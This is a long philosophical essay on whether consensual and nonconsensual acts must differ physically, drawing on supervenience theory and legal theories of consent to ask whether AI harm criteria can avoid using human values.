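# The supervenience reply: whether consensual and nonconsensual acts differ physically, and what that means for value-neutral harm criteria in AI

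## The search for a harm criterion that needs no human values

Designers of AI systems need some way to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and some researchers would like a value-neutral criterion, meaning a test for harm or safety that uses no information about what humans want or value. Consent is a standard difficulty for such tests. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut in the same place, and the surgeon's cut seems to be acceptable because the patient agreed to it. The supervenience reply is that the two cuts belong to situations that differ physically, so a test confined to physical facts has a difference to detect. The reply has no single author. Its parts come from AI safety debates over how to limit a system's side effects and how much a system should know about people, and from older philosophical work on consent and on supervenience, in which facts of one kind cannot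 vary unless facts of another kind do.

### Safety without human models

Much research on making advanced AI safe relies on human preferences. People find their values hard to write down, so researchers have a system learn them from what people say they prefer, how they behave, and which results they approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged the field to put more effort into approaches that don't require a system to learn human values.

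Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" for any learned model grounded in expressions of human values, or in the processes that generate those expressions. They extend the term to models of other aspects of human thought or behaviour, even where nobody set out to capture preferences, so a system that predicts how commuters will react to a cancelled train has a human model. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval or a quick impression, and they associate human models with the procedures. A model that predicts whether someone would say yes or no to a described outcome has learned what that person approves of, and people sometimes approve of things they would reject after longer thought.

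The post listed specific hazards of human models, among them easier manipulation of people and weaker independent checks on a system's output. It complained that concrete, engineering-minded safety research almost always took human modelling for granted. Human modelling is part of the basic setup of both value learning and debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The exceptions it listed included impact measures (penalties on how much a system changes the world), methods for keeping a system safely interruptible, and confinement. The post did not present its case as decisive, and it conceded that impact measures make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, and that such agents probably have to model humans anyway.

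Designers also want a value-neutral test because a safety test is largely meant to protect against the system having learned the wrong values. A test that itself relies on learned values will fail in the same circumstances and for the same reason. If a value-based test were flawless, designers could have the system aim at whatever the test ranks highest, and they would have no alignment problem left to solve.

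### Value-laden categories

A harm criterion that needs no human values is hard to find because many categories that sound factual depend on what people care about. A category is value-laden when an agent cannot apply it reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. "Important side effect" is an example. Suppose an AI system must cure cancer without important side effects. One cure raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which most people would probably not mind. Another raises serotonin, a signalling chemical involved in mood, by 5% and markedly changes the patient's emotional state, which most people would mind a good deal.

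A good model of human biology produces both forecasts, but not the judgment that the change in serotonin matters and the change in thyroid-stimulating hormone does not. More physiological data would improve the forecasts but would not settle which changes matter, because there are endlessly many ways to rank outcomes, each sensitive to different variables, and nothing in the biology singles out the human one. People who agree entirely about what vodka does to the body may still disagree about whether to call it a poison. This is easy to miss because the human ranking feels like common sense to anyone who already holds it.

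This explains the appeal of criteria that are deliberately too broad. A designer might have the system minimise all side effects, or check each one with a human operator, so that it never has to identify the bad ones. "Any change" covers far more than "bad change", but it may take much less to describe because it does not depend on what people care about. The drawback is that the system also avoids, or checks with the operator, many changes that nobody minds.

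The dispute is over whether harm itself is value-laden. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claims that no one can completely specify harm for an AI system, citing amputation and chemotherapy, which may or may not count as harm depending on the case. The paper's first version only sketches a proof, so its examples are more convincing than its impossibility claim.

### Physical harm in system safety

Engineers have for decades used what looks like a value-neutral criterion for harm. System safety, the discipline behind safety assessment in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, aims to reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Its practitioners have mostly taken harm to mean physical damage to people, property and, more recently, the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, give three reasons why this focus worked. Hardly anyone disputes that physical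 damage is bad, which made it a politically neutral target for regulation. Investigators can also observe and measure it. Finally, the older systems followed fixed rules in narrow domains and could do little harm of other kinds.

"Neutral" here means uncontroversial, which is weaker than value-neutral. Engineers settled on physical damage because nearly everybody minds it. Deciding how much risk is "acceptable" also involves value judgements, and there is no universal standard for it, as Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Still, once people have made those choices, a machine could apply the resulting test (no burns, no fractures) without understanding why they made them, which is roughly the aim of the search for a value-neutral criterion.

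Several works from 2025 dispute whether physical harm is enough when the system is an AI. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm, broadly understood as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and cite chatbots that have sent users abusive messages. They do not add systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms, because they think existing risk assessment methods cannot handle such diffuse and slow effects. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* goes further and includes social harm alongside physical and psychological harm. Harding (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, takes up the underlying question of whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering or the prevention of harm in general. Fearnley and Habli describe this widening as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. They take as their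 baseline the engineering conception found in standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, and decline to say whether the widening is progress.

Each extension makes the criterion more value-laden, since what distresses people depends on what they mind. Consent, however, raises a problem even for physical damage, the undisputed core of the concept, because an incision damages a person's body whoever makes it and whether or not that person consented.

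### The same movements in different acts

It is uncontroversial that the harm an unsafe action does depends on its context, and that what is trivial in one place may be disastrous in another. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples is a robot that spills water, either in a laboratory or in the home of a person who needs assistance. A physical test can account for this difference because a camera would show it.

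Consent produces harder cases. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd observes that consent can turn a battery into a handshake and a theft into a gift. Surgery may involve the same incision as a battery, and boxing the same punch to the jaw as an assault. A wallet passes from one hand to another in the same way whether its owner gives it freely or out of fear.

A harm test based on movements can fail in practice, even if attackers do not usually move like surgeons, because a skilful operation can itself be an assault. In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1905, a surgeon who was to operate on a woman's right ear found it less diseased than he had expected and decided to operate on the left ear instead. Her family physician, who attended at her request, confirmed the diagnosis. The surgeon removed part of the drum membrane and scraped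 away diseased tissue, skilfully and, in the court's description, successfully. The patient sued for assault and battery, claiming among other things that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing. When the case returned on appeal, Lewis (1906), in the second *Mohr v. Williams* opinion, restated the holding that if the surgeon had no express or implied consent, the operation was wrongful and in law an assault and battery. If she had agreed beforehand to surgery on the left ear, the same movements would not have wronged her.

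The counterexample, set out as an argument, runs as follows.

1. Some pairs of acts consist of the same bodily movements, although one act is harmful and the other is not.
2. A test that takes only bodily movements as its input gives the same verdict on both acts in such a pair.
3. A correct test for harm gives them different verdicts.
4. So no test that takes only bodily movements as its input is a correct test for harm.

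The second premise is a matter of logic. Write m(a) for the movements in act a, and let the verdict be T(a) = f(m(a)) for some function f. If m(a) = m(b), then T(a) = T(b). When surgery and a battery involve the same movements, the test must therefore either condemn both, which forbids surgery, or permit both, which allows battery. Adding bodily injury to the input does not distinguish the operation in *Mohr v. Williams* from a consensual one, because the same tissue would have been removed with consent. Nor does it help identify theft, which need not injure anybody.

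The pairs are a little less tidy in law than in philosophy. In *R v Brown*, an English case reported in 1994, the House of Lords upheld the convictions of a group of men for injuries inflicted during sadomasochistic sex. According to LawProf's summary, Lord Templeman stated that consent is a defence to assault or battery, but not where the act causes actual bodily harm or worse, unless the harm results from a lawful activity such as surgery, boxing or tattooing. A boxer's consent therefore protects his opponent partly because the law accepts boxing. A test meant to track English law would have to account for both the agreement and the legal standing of the practice, which makes the physical movements an even poorer guide.

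### Setbacks and wrongs

The first premise of the argument uses the word "harmful", and philosophers of law distinguish two senses of harm. In *Harm to Self*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) summarises them as a setback to a person's interests and a wrong, meaning a violation of that person's rights. He calls a setback to which the person consented a "non-wrongful harm", and he also recognises rare wrongs that set back no interest. For the principle that the state may criminalise conduct to prevent harm to others, he counts something as harm only if it is both a setback and a wrong. He remarks elsewhere that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though only human beings can invade someone's interests.

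Consent directly affects whether a person is wronged. Gerald Dworkin's *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) examines the maxim, which Feinberg relies on here, that a person cannot be wrongfully harmed by conduct to which he has fully consented. He may well still suffer a setback. A boxer with a broken jaw is as badly injured as someone whose jaw is broken in a street assault, and a gift can leave the giver poorer by the same amount as a theft. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, also uses "harm" for the setback when he proposes that John Stuart Mill should have allowed intervention only against non-consensual harm, a phrase that would be redundant if consent abolished harm. Surgery is more complicated, because the incision is a setback only if it is counted separately from the cure.

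So the first premise is plainly true of boxing and assault if "harmful" means wrongful, and doubtful if it means setting back an interest. A defender of value-neutral criteria could propose a test for setbacks alone, leaving wrongs to the courts. Such a test could consistently classify both a boxing match and a street assault as harmful. It might also classify a skilful operation on an unwilling patient as harmless, which is hard to accept in a safety test. And it would probably not be value-neutral in the sense that matters for AI. Feinberg calls the setback sense "non-normative" because it does not presuppose a violated right, but to know whether an event sets back someone's interests, a system must know what that person has a stake in, which often depends on what the person wants. He concedes that once legislators have the rules they need for weighing harms against each other, the harm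 principle has lost "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

Even if harm includes the wrong, the argument applies only to tests whose input is bodily movement, perhaps along with the resulting injury. Ruling out value-neutral criteria in general requires a further premise, that only information about human values separates a consensual act from its nonconsensual counterpart. The supervenience reply to this premise is that two acts cannot differ in whether they are consensual unless their situations also differ physically, whether in the brain states of the people involved, in what they communicated beforehand, or in the history that led up to the act. A test whose input includes enough of those physical facts can therefore give the two acts different verdicts without being supplied with information about human values.

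However, the physical facts in question are largely facts about people. An AI system's world-model represents the state of the world and predicts what will follow. To register a patient's agreement, it would have to represent much of what people think and say to one another. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model covers human thought and behaviour as well as preferences, so a system that can detect the difference between consensual and nonconsensual acts may already contain the kind of model that the search for a value-neutral criterion was meant to avoid.

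## The supervenience reply, premise by premise

A set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B when two things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) stresses the word "cannot". If every tall person in a village owned a bicycle and no short person did, no two villagers would differ in bicycle ownership without differing in height. But this pattern would be accidental, and a short newcomer with a bicycle would break it, so bicycle ownership does not supervene on height.

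### St Francis and his double

The standard moral example comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952). If St Francis was a good man, any man exactly like him in every non-evaluative respect must also have been good. Anyone who said that the two men matched in character, conduct and circumstances but that only one was good would seem not to understand the word "good". Hare said the term "supervenience" was already in use in Oxford in the 1940s, and he did not claim to have coined it. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that two events could not be alike in all physical respects but differ in some mental respect.

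Jaegwon Kim, in *Concepts of supervenience* (1984), distinguished a weak reading of "could not" from a strong one and compared both with a global one. The definitions use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. B(x, w) stands for all the B-properties that x has in world w, and B(w) stands for the way the B-properties are distributed over the whole of w. A(x, w) and A(w) are defined the same way for the A-properties.

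- Weak supervenience: things in the same world that are alike in B are alike in A. In symbols, ∀w ∀x, y ∈ w: B(x, w) = B(y, w) → A(x, w) = A(y, w).
- Strong supervenience: possible things that are alike in B are alike in A, even if they belong to different worlds. In symbols, ∀w₁, w₂ ∀x ∈ w₁ ∀y ∈ w₂: B(x, w₁) = B(y, w₂) → A(x, w₁) = A(y, w₂).
- Global supervenience: worlds with the same overall distribution of B-properties have the same overall distribution of A-properties. In symbols, ∀w₁, w₂: B(w₁) = B(w₂) → A(w₁) = A(w₂).

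On the weak reading, a double of St Francis in the same world must be good, but there may be another world in which nobody like him is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes "utilitarian" worlds, where right acts are those that maximise happiness, and "Kantian" worlds, where right acts are those that satisfy the categorical imperative. Only weak supervenience allows both kinds of world. Hare later said that he meant only the weak form. *Non-factualism and evaluative supervenience* (2024) says he was mistaken about his own example, and the phrase "there could not have been another man" does sound like the strong form.

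The supervenience reply needs more than weak supervenience. A system that chooses between actions compares futures, each of which belongs to a different possible world. If moral principles could differ between these worlds with no physical sign of the difference, no physical test could rank the futures.

### Identical where, and at what grain

A counterfeit banknote could match a genuine one atom for atom, serial number included. No examination of the two notes could tell them apart, though the central bank printed one and a counterfeiter printed the other. Even if any traces the counterfeiter left elsewhere, such as an ink stain or an accomplice's memory, have faded beyond recovery, the notes still differ, but only in their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a forged painting. A copy of El Greco's *View of Toledo*, exact to the last microphysical detail,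 has the original's shape, weight and colours, but El Greco did not paint it and it would sell for much less at Sotheby's.

So "physically identical" can mean at least two things. The notes are identical within the space that each occupies now, but not if the comparison includes the whole world and its past. Terence Horgan proposed in 1982 that philosophers apply supervenience to regions of space and time. In those terms, genuineness does not supervene on the region that contains only the note, though it may well supervene on a larger region that includes the press and the bank. Global supervenience suits such cases because it allows the supervenience base, the facts on which a property supervenes, to lie partly outside the thing that has the property. Strong supervenience can accommodate them too, if relational properties such as "printed by the central bank" count as B-properties.

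Descriptions also differ in grain. A finer description keeps differences that a coarser one discards. Two banknotes of the same denomination look the same to a shopkeeper, but a scanner distinguishes them by serial number.

Both limits apply to the claim that surgery and battery can be "the same act physically", which rests on comparing a small region (the table, the blade, a few minutes) at a coarse grain (the path of the cut). Let p(a) be the complete physical history of the world with act a marked on it, and let m(a) be the bodily movements in a. These movements are a small part of p(a), so two acts can have the same movements, m(a) = m(b), and different histories, p(a) ≠ p(b), just as two different books can share a sentence.

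### The argument

With the wider sense of "physical" in place, the reply runs as follows.

1. There is no moral difference without a non-moral difference.
2. The relevant non-moral facts supervene on the physical facts of the whole world, past included.
3. So every pair of acts, one consensual and the other not, differs physically somewhere.
4. A criterion defined over all physical facts can be sensitive to any physical difference.
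5. So the pairs do not refute value-neutral criteria.

Step 3 relies on supervenience being transitive, meaning that if A supervenes on B and B on C, then A supervenes on C. The result is only as strong as the weaker premise. If moral facts supervene on mental facts with absolute necessity, but mental facts supervene on physical facts only because of the laws of nature, then moral facts supervene on physical facts only in worlds that share those laws.

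### Who denies that moral differences need non-moral ones

Most philosophers accept step 1, often without much argument. Those who argue for it usually start from cases, such as a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for another act to involve the same sum, the same method, the same trust from the client and all the same consequences, and yet be right. Henry Sidgwick gave a more general reason. He thought that we have to accept arbitrary facts in the physical world, but that we cannot admit unexplained variation of that sort in right and wrong.

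Few philosophers reject moral supervenience. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, calls it an almost universally accepted dogma and urges non-naturalists, who hold that moral properties are irreducible to natural ones, to give it up. Suppose utilitarianism is true and the driver of a runaway trolley may kill one person to save five. We can still conceive of a world just like ours in all natural respects in which deontology is true and the driver may not do so, because deontologists would be mistaken but not confused about the concepts. Hattiangadi argues that, in the special case of morality, we may infer that such a world is possible because it is conceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of its being any of several numbers, without supposing that two possible plutonium atoms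 could differ in their number of protons.

Gideon Rosen's *What is normative necessity?* (2020) takes a more moderate position, arguing that if non-naturalism is true, ethical facts supervene on natural facts with normative rather than metaphysical necessity. A claim is normatively necessary when it would have been true however the non-normative facts had turned out. The reply needs no more than this, because an AI system deciding whether to make an incision has to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it did not, and on Rosen's account the basic moral principles are the same in both cases.

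Other doubts concern "thick" ethical concepts such as courage, which both describe and evaluate. Jonathan Dancy and Debbie Roberts suggest that thick properties sometimes best explain why an act is right or wrong, and that nobody has shown that wholly non-ethical facts can always explain the thick properties. Consent may be a thick concept, if calling an act consensual already means partly approving of it. But thick properties could supervene on non-ethical facts even if those facts don't fully explain them. It is very hard to believe that an act could be brave in one world but not in another that matches it in every non-ethical respect.

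Nicholas Sturgeon doubts that anyone can describe the supervenience base in a way that is both interesting and acceptable to all sides. For example, if goodness simply is pleasantness, then pleasantness is a moral property, and two situations that differ only in how pleasant they are differ morally with no non-moral difference. This would make step 1 false as worded, but it would barely weaken the reply, because a difference in pleasantness presumably involves a physical difference in somebody's brain.

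Rosen and Hattiangadi argue about whether the fundamental principles of morality could have been different. Neither gives a reason to think that, under our actual principles, two physically indistinguishable operations could differ in whether they wronged the patient. So for the purposes of the reply, Step 1 is safer than the size of the philosophical literature suggests.

### Minds and matter

St Francis's double matches him in character and personality. These are broadly psychological traits, so Hare's example does not by itself establish anything about physical facts. Step 2 is meant to connect the two. In *Psychophysical supervenience*, a chapter of his 1993 book *Supervenience and Mind*, Kim asks the reader to imagine an atom-for-atom replica of a living person. Would the replica share the original's anxieties, likes and dislikes, and feel pain and remorse in the same way? Anyone who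 answers yes accepts that mental properties supervene on physical ones in some form.

Most dualists, who hold that minds are something over and above matter, accept a version of the claim that two situations cannot differ mentally without differing physically. David Chalmers thinks that a "zombie", a being physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience, is possible in the broadest sense. But philosophers widely agree that the laws connecting minds with bodies rule zombies out in the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the dispute in the strength of the "cannot", which is whether the mental supervenes on the physical with metaphysical necessity or only with nomological necessity, that is, given the laws of nature. An AI system will only operate under the actual laws, so nomological necessity is enough for the reply.

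A less common sort of dualist, who thinks souls make choices that no law ties to the state of the brain, could still reject step 2. On this view, two patients could match in every physical detail, past included, while one soul agreed to the operation and the other refused. The refusal would have to leave no physical trace in speech, gesture or neural activity, so a human surgeon could not detect it either. Supernatural beings raise a similar difficulty, because their dealings with each other might matter morally without altering anything physical. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously should reject step 2. For everyone else, it is about as secure as a philosophical premise gets, provided the base includes the past. The relevant facts also include legal standing and social roles, which, like the banknote, depend on earlier events.

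### A difference somewhere

The inference to step 3 has a gap if "supervene" means global supervenience in the form given above, because that form compares whole worlds, and a surgery and a battery may take place in the same world. In 1987, Brad Petrie described a world that contains only two objects. Both have the one base property being considered, but only one has the supervening property. Taken alone, this world does not contradict global supervenience. R. Cranston Paull and Theodore Sider replied in 1992 that one or two worlds are not enough to judge a claim about all worlds, and they used a further principle to derive a violation of global supervenience. However, that principle concerns intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its surroundings, and being consensual does not seem intrinsic.

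Strong global supervenience closes the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* says that A strongly globally supervenes on B when every way of matching up the contents of two worlds that preserves B also preserves A. The two worlds can be the same world. So if consent supervenes on the physical in this sense, any two acts that could be swapped while leaving every physical property and relation in place must be both consensual or both nonconsensual. A consensual act and a nonconsensual one must therefore occupy different places in the world's physical pattern.

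Two consensual operations also differ physically, since they take place in different rooms or on different days, with different patients. Practically any two actual acts differ physically in some way, so step 3, read literally, hardly needs the premises above it. Those premises add that no complete physical description fits both a consensual act and a nonconsensual one. Two operations with different moral statuses must therefore differ physically, though many physical differences make no difference to moral status.

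Supervenience also sets no minimum size for the physical difference. The encyclopedia's supplement lists a separate, similarity-based form, on which a large difference in A requires a large difference in B. Nothing in the reply supports that form for consent, and a small physical difference might separate a serious wrong from a harmless act.

### The function that exists

Step 4 is true, but it is easy to read too much into it. Let V(a) be the correct verdict on act a. Supervenience guarantees a function F such that V(a) = F(p(a)) for every act. For each complete physical description P that fits at least one act, all the acts that fit P have the same moral status, so we can define F(P) as the verdict they share. The earlier test, T(a) = f(m(a)), failed because acts with the same movements could need different verdicts, whereas acts with the same complete physical description cannot.

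F is in effect a vast lookup table that pairs each complete physical history of the world with "harmful" or "not harmful". The proof shows that such a table exists as a mathematical object, but it doesn't provide a way to fill in the labels. The obvious method is to judge each case, which requires using what one knows about human values.

A rule can also distinguish the two acts and still judge them wrongly, as a rule that permits the battery and forbids the surgery does. Suppose a complete physical description consisted of only ten yes-or-no facts. There would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions and 2¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, possible tables marking each description as permitted or forbidden. All of these tables use purely physical inputs, and physics gives no reason to prefer one over another. A real description would have far more than ten entries.

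One might hope that supervenience at least guarantees some manageable physical property to go with each moral one. Kim's other formulation of strong supervenience seems to promise this:

□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

Here F stands for a property, no longer for the table. The formula means that, necessarily, anything with an A-property F also has some B-property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. This formulation is stronger than the one about alike and different things, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two are equivalent if B-properties include anything that can be built from B-properties with "not", quantifiers such as "every", and infinitely long strings of "and" and "or". G may then be just a complete description of a single case. The physical counterpart of "nonconsensual" may be the endless list "fits P₁, or P₂, or P₃, ...", which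 is the lookup table written out as a sentence. Supervenience leaves open whether the descriptions on that list share a pattern that would let anyone shorten it.

Philosophers of ethics have long recognized this gap between knowing that a function exists and knowing which function it is. Simon Blackburn based an argument against moral realism on it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ethics reconstructs him as holding that, as a conceptual truth, acts alike in all natural respects are alike ethically, but that no particular natural description of an act conceptually entails an ethical verdict. Whether or not his conclusion is right, these two claims are consistent. A person could be certain that physically identical acts deserve the same verdict without knowing what the verdict is. Joseph Raz doubted supervenience for a related reason, which was that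 it neither supplies specific principles that explain the ethical features of things nor guarantees that we can find any. This seems a better reason to expect less of the thesis than to doubt it.

The table's inputs are value-neutral because they are all physical facts, but its entries are not if people filled them in by consulting their values. The engineers' test for burns and fractures also embodies a human choice, but people can write that test down in a few lines and check it. Nobody can write out the table, so a designer would have to find a short rule that reproduces it or have a system learn an approximation from human judgements. A value-neutral criterion was meant to avoid the need to learn from human judgements.

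### Existence, representation and weight

Step 5 therefore holds in a limited sense. The reply exposes a logical mistake in the argument that no function of the physical facts could separate surgery from battery. The five steps do not bear on the different claim that nobody could write down such a function without drawing on human values.

The reply makes several claims, each of which could fail even if the one before it holds. The first is that any consensual act differs physically from its nonconsensual counterpart. The premises support this well. The second is that an AI system can represent the difference, which depends on its sensors, its memory and how detailed its world-model is. For example, a machine that examines only paper and ink cannot tell a genuine banknote from a perfect counterfeit, because the difference lies in past events that the machine never recorded.

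The most demanding claim is that a value-neutral rule can give the difference the right weight. Imagine a machine with a complete record of where both notes came from. One was printed at the central bank and the other in a cellar, one travelled in a blue van and the other in a white one, and one was printed on a Tuesday. The machine represents all these physical differences equally well. To sort the notes correctly, it must treat where each note was printed as decisive and ignore the van and the day. The reason for doing so lies in human monetary arrangements, which the record describes but does not mark as what matters.

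## Where the physical difference between consent and its absence lies

Supervenience guarantees that a consensual operation differs physically from a battery, but it does not tell us where the difference lies. That depends on what consent is, and philosophers of law disagree about that. Some think consent is a state of mind, and others think it requires words or signs. Most also hold that a yes can be invalid if the person was deceived, threatened or unable to decide, so the physical difference can lie partly in other people and earlier events.

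One can test any proposed location, such as the patient's brain or the operating theatre, by comparing two acts that are physically identical there. If only one of them is consensual, the supervenience base must extend beyond that location.

### A decision in the brain

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, places consent in the mind. She thinks autonomy is the ability to change other people's rights and duties by an act of will, so consent has to be a mental state. She compares it to mens rea, the guilty state of mind in criminal law, and concludes that to consent to an act, a person must intend the very thing that the other party would be culpable for if there were no consent. A patient who consents to an incision intends that the surgeon cut her. The patient does not have to say or do anything, although Hurd allows that the law may have practical reasons to require some observable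 sign.

Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees with Hurd that consent is a mental state but disagrees about which one. He doubts that anyone can intend another person's act, and he notes that people who give permission are often relieved when nobody uses it. Someone may let a neighbour park in her drive and hope that he won't. On Alexander's view, she consents because she gives up her moral objection to his parking there. According to *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019), Peter Westen thinks the mental state is acquiescence, and Kimberly Ferzan thinks it is a decision that the contact is "ok with me".

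These philosophers disagree about what an ideal brain scanner would have to look for, but they would all scan the same person. It is less obvious when they should scan her. A patient under general anaesthetic is unconscious during surgery, so she is not deciding anything then. If the operation is consensual, that is because of a decision she made earlier, which her brain may now hold only as a memory. So even a purely mental theory of consent has to include earlier mental states to explain how ordinary surgery can be consensual.

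The brain that differs may also be far from the act. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a father who sees through a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot speak to him and does not want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo argues that the father has consented and that the son has not violated his consent, although the attempt was still disrespectful. He admits that not everyone will share this intuition. If he is right, whether the son commits theft could depend on a difference in the father's brain, even if everything around the car were physically the same.

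### Words and signs

Tom Dougherty, the best-known recent critic of the mental theory, argued in a 2015 article that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. *Does morally valid consent require communication?* (Smith, 2024) explains that part of his case concerns accountability. If one person acts without another's consent, the second should be able to confront the first and expect him to make up for it. For that, both must believe that she did not consent, and each must believe that the other believes it. Dougherty thinks that people can create this common belief only through something public.

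Ordinary speech gives the view some support. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, describes the sentence "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" as odd, though it also reports that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a mental state. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, treats signs such as a signed form as evidence of consent, not part of it, roughly as a receipt is evidence of a purchase.

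Some theories that require behaviour for consent hold that behaviour can be enough by itself, while hybrid theories also require a suitable attitude. They also differ over whether the message has to reach the other person. Suppose a woman emails a friend permission to borrow her bicycle, but the message goes into his spam folder. If consent requires him to understand the message, part of the physical difference lies in his brain. If trying to communicate is enough, the difference lies in her brain and in what she typed and sent.

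Victor Tadros defends the weaker requirement, that the person consenting at least try to communicate. As Renzo reconstructs the argument, a duty rules out certain options when a person deliberates, and consenting means intending to lift that restriction. People cannot intend what they believe is impossible, and they cannot change how someone else deliberates without trying to tell him something. In reply, Renzo gives the example of the father at the camera, who seems to release his son from a duty without trying to influence his son's thinking. Renzo proposes that full consent requires a mental state in the person who consents and sensitivity to that state in the other person. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective and may leave a duty to apologise or explain. This too puts part of the physical difference in the second person's brain, even if no message passes between them.

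These theories disagree about some cases in which two patients sign the same form with the same pen strokes. One patient wants the operation, and the other has privately decided against it but is too embarrassed to refuse in front of the nurse. If behaviour alone is enough for consent, both have consented. On the mental and hybrid theories, only the willing patient has, and the physical difference is in the patients' brains.

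*O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* reached a Massachusetts court in 1891. A woman had joined a line of newly arrived immigrants who were receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm. According to Hurd's (2005) review article *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, the woman did not realise she was about to receive an injection, so she did not choose it, and the doctor had no reasonable basis for suspecting this. Hurd concludes that he violated the woman's rights but deserves to be excused.

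In the other pair, the patients' brains match but their outward signs differ. Both are glad to have the operation, but one says so and the other is too shy to speak. The surgeon operates on both. On the mental theory both have consented, while on the hybrid theory, or any other that requires behaviour, only the patient who spoke has. On theories that require behaviour, the physical difference between consent and its absence here lies in the movements of the patient's mouth and the sound that reached the surgeon.

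Philosophers have argued over such cases mostly in the context of sex. Dougherty describes two shy and inexperienced people who are both willing but never communicate it. He accepts that on his view the sex is nonconsensual and impermissible, but he thinks it is much less bad than sex with an unwilling person, and he would let the criminal law treat the two differently or leave the milder wrong unpunished. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) disagree with his view in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, holding that consent consists entirely of an attitude. According to Dougherty, they nevertheless allow that a man acts culpably if he proceeds while believing there is a significant risk that a woman is unwilling, even if she wants him to.

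So each side gives moral weight to what the other side takes consent to be. Dougherty cares about the private attitude because it affects how serious the wrong is, and his opponents care about signs because they affect how blameworthy the agent is. A harm test with only a yes-or-no result might need just one of these facts, but a test that also graded the seriousness of the act and the agent's fault would need both, whichever theory is correct.

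### Lies, threats and changes of mind

A person may be willing and clearly say yes without giving valid consent. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, call consent valid when it succeeds in waiving a right. The usual conditions are that the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information and is free from coercion.

Of the conditions for consent, capacity depends most directly on the person's brain, which drink, illness and immaturity affect. Hurd thinks a person lacks the capacity to consent under the same conditions that excuse a criminal defendant: youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication and extreme provocation. But where the law defines youth by age, two patients with matching brains could fall on opposite sides of the legal limit, and the physical difference between them would be that one was born a little earlier.

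Whether someone is adequately informed also depends on facts about other people. Suppose two surgeons tell their patients, in the same words and tone, that they have performed an operation forty times. The patients' brains respond in the same way, and both say yes. One surgeon is telling the truth, and the other has never performed the operation. If the lie is serious enough to invalidate consent, the relevant difference is in the surgeons' memories and careers, and examining the patients would not reveal it. Hurd cites a New York case in which a woman agreed to sex with a man she took for her boyfriend, who was actually his identical twin. Because the twins looked alike, even a good photograph of the man might not have settled whether she had agreed to sex with him.

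Not every lie invalidates consent. A surgeon who lies about which football team he supports has presumably not committed battery. Alexander (2014) calls the question of what information valid consent requires difficult and undertheorised, so there is no agreed list of which facts about the surgeon belong in the supervenience base.

A threat made last week normally leaves a memory, so the threatened patient's brain differs from that of a willing one. To hold the brain fixed, suppose another patient has an equally vivid but false memory of the same threat. Both sign the consent form out of the same fear, but only one was threatened. Someone who thinks fear alone invalidates consent will treat the two patients alike and needs to examine only their brains. Hurd, however, counts only "non-natural duress" as defeating consent. Under this condition, a patient who agrees to an amputation because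 gangrene will otherwise kill her gives valid consent, even though she may be terrified and have no decent alternative. Hurd's condition therefore depends on whether a person created the danger, which is a fact about the past.

Alexander (1996) rejects Hurd's comparison with criminal excuses and holds that a yes given in response to an illegal threat is not consent. On this view, whether someone consented also depends on what legislatures and courts have done, because their actions determine which threats are illegal. Two patients in different countries could say yes after hearing the same words from the same sort of person, and only one of them might have consented.

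A 1992 Texas case shows why it matters when a record begins. A stranger with a knife broke into a woman's apartment. Fearing that he would stab her if she resisted and that she might contract AIDS, she agreed to submit if he wore a condom. A grand jury refused to indict him for rape, and an unnamed participant later said that several jurors had regarded the apparent bargain as consent. Westen thinks the jurors confused factual consent, which is acquiescence of any kind, with the legal consent that makes an act permissible. Hurd goes further and argues that acquiescence at knifepoint should not be called consent. A recording that started with the woman's request would include the bargain but omit the armed break-in that made it worthless.

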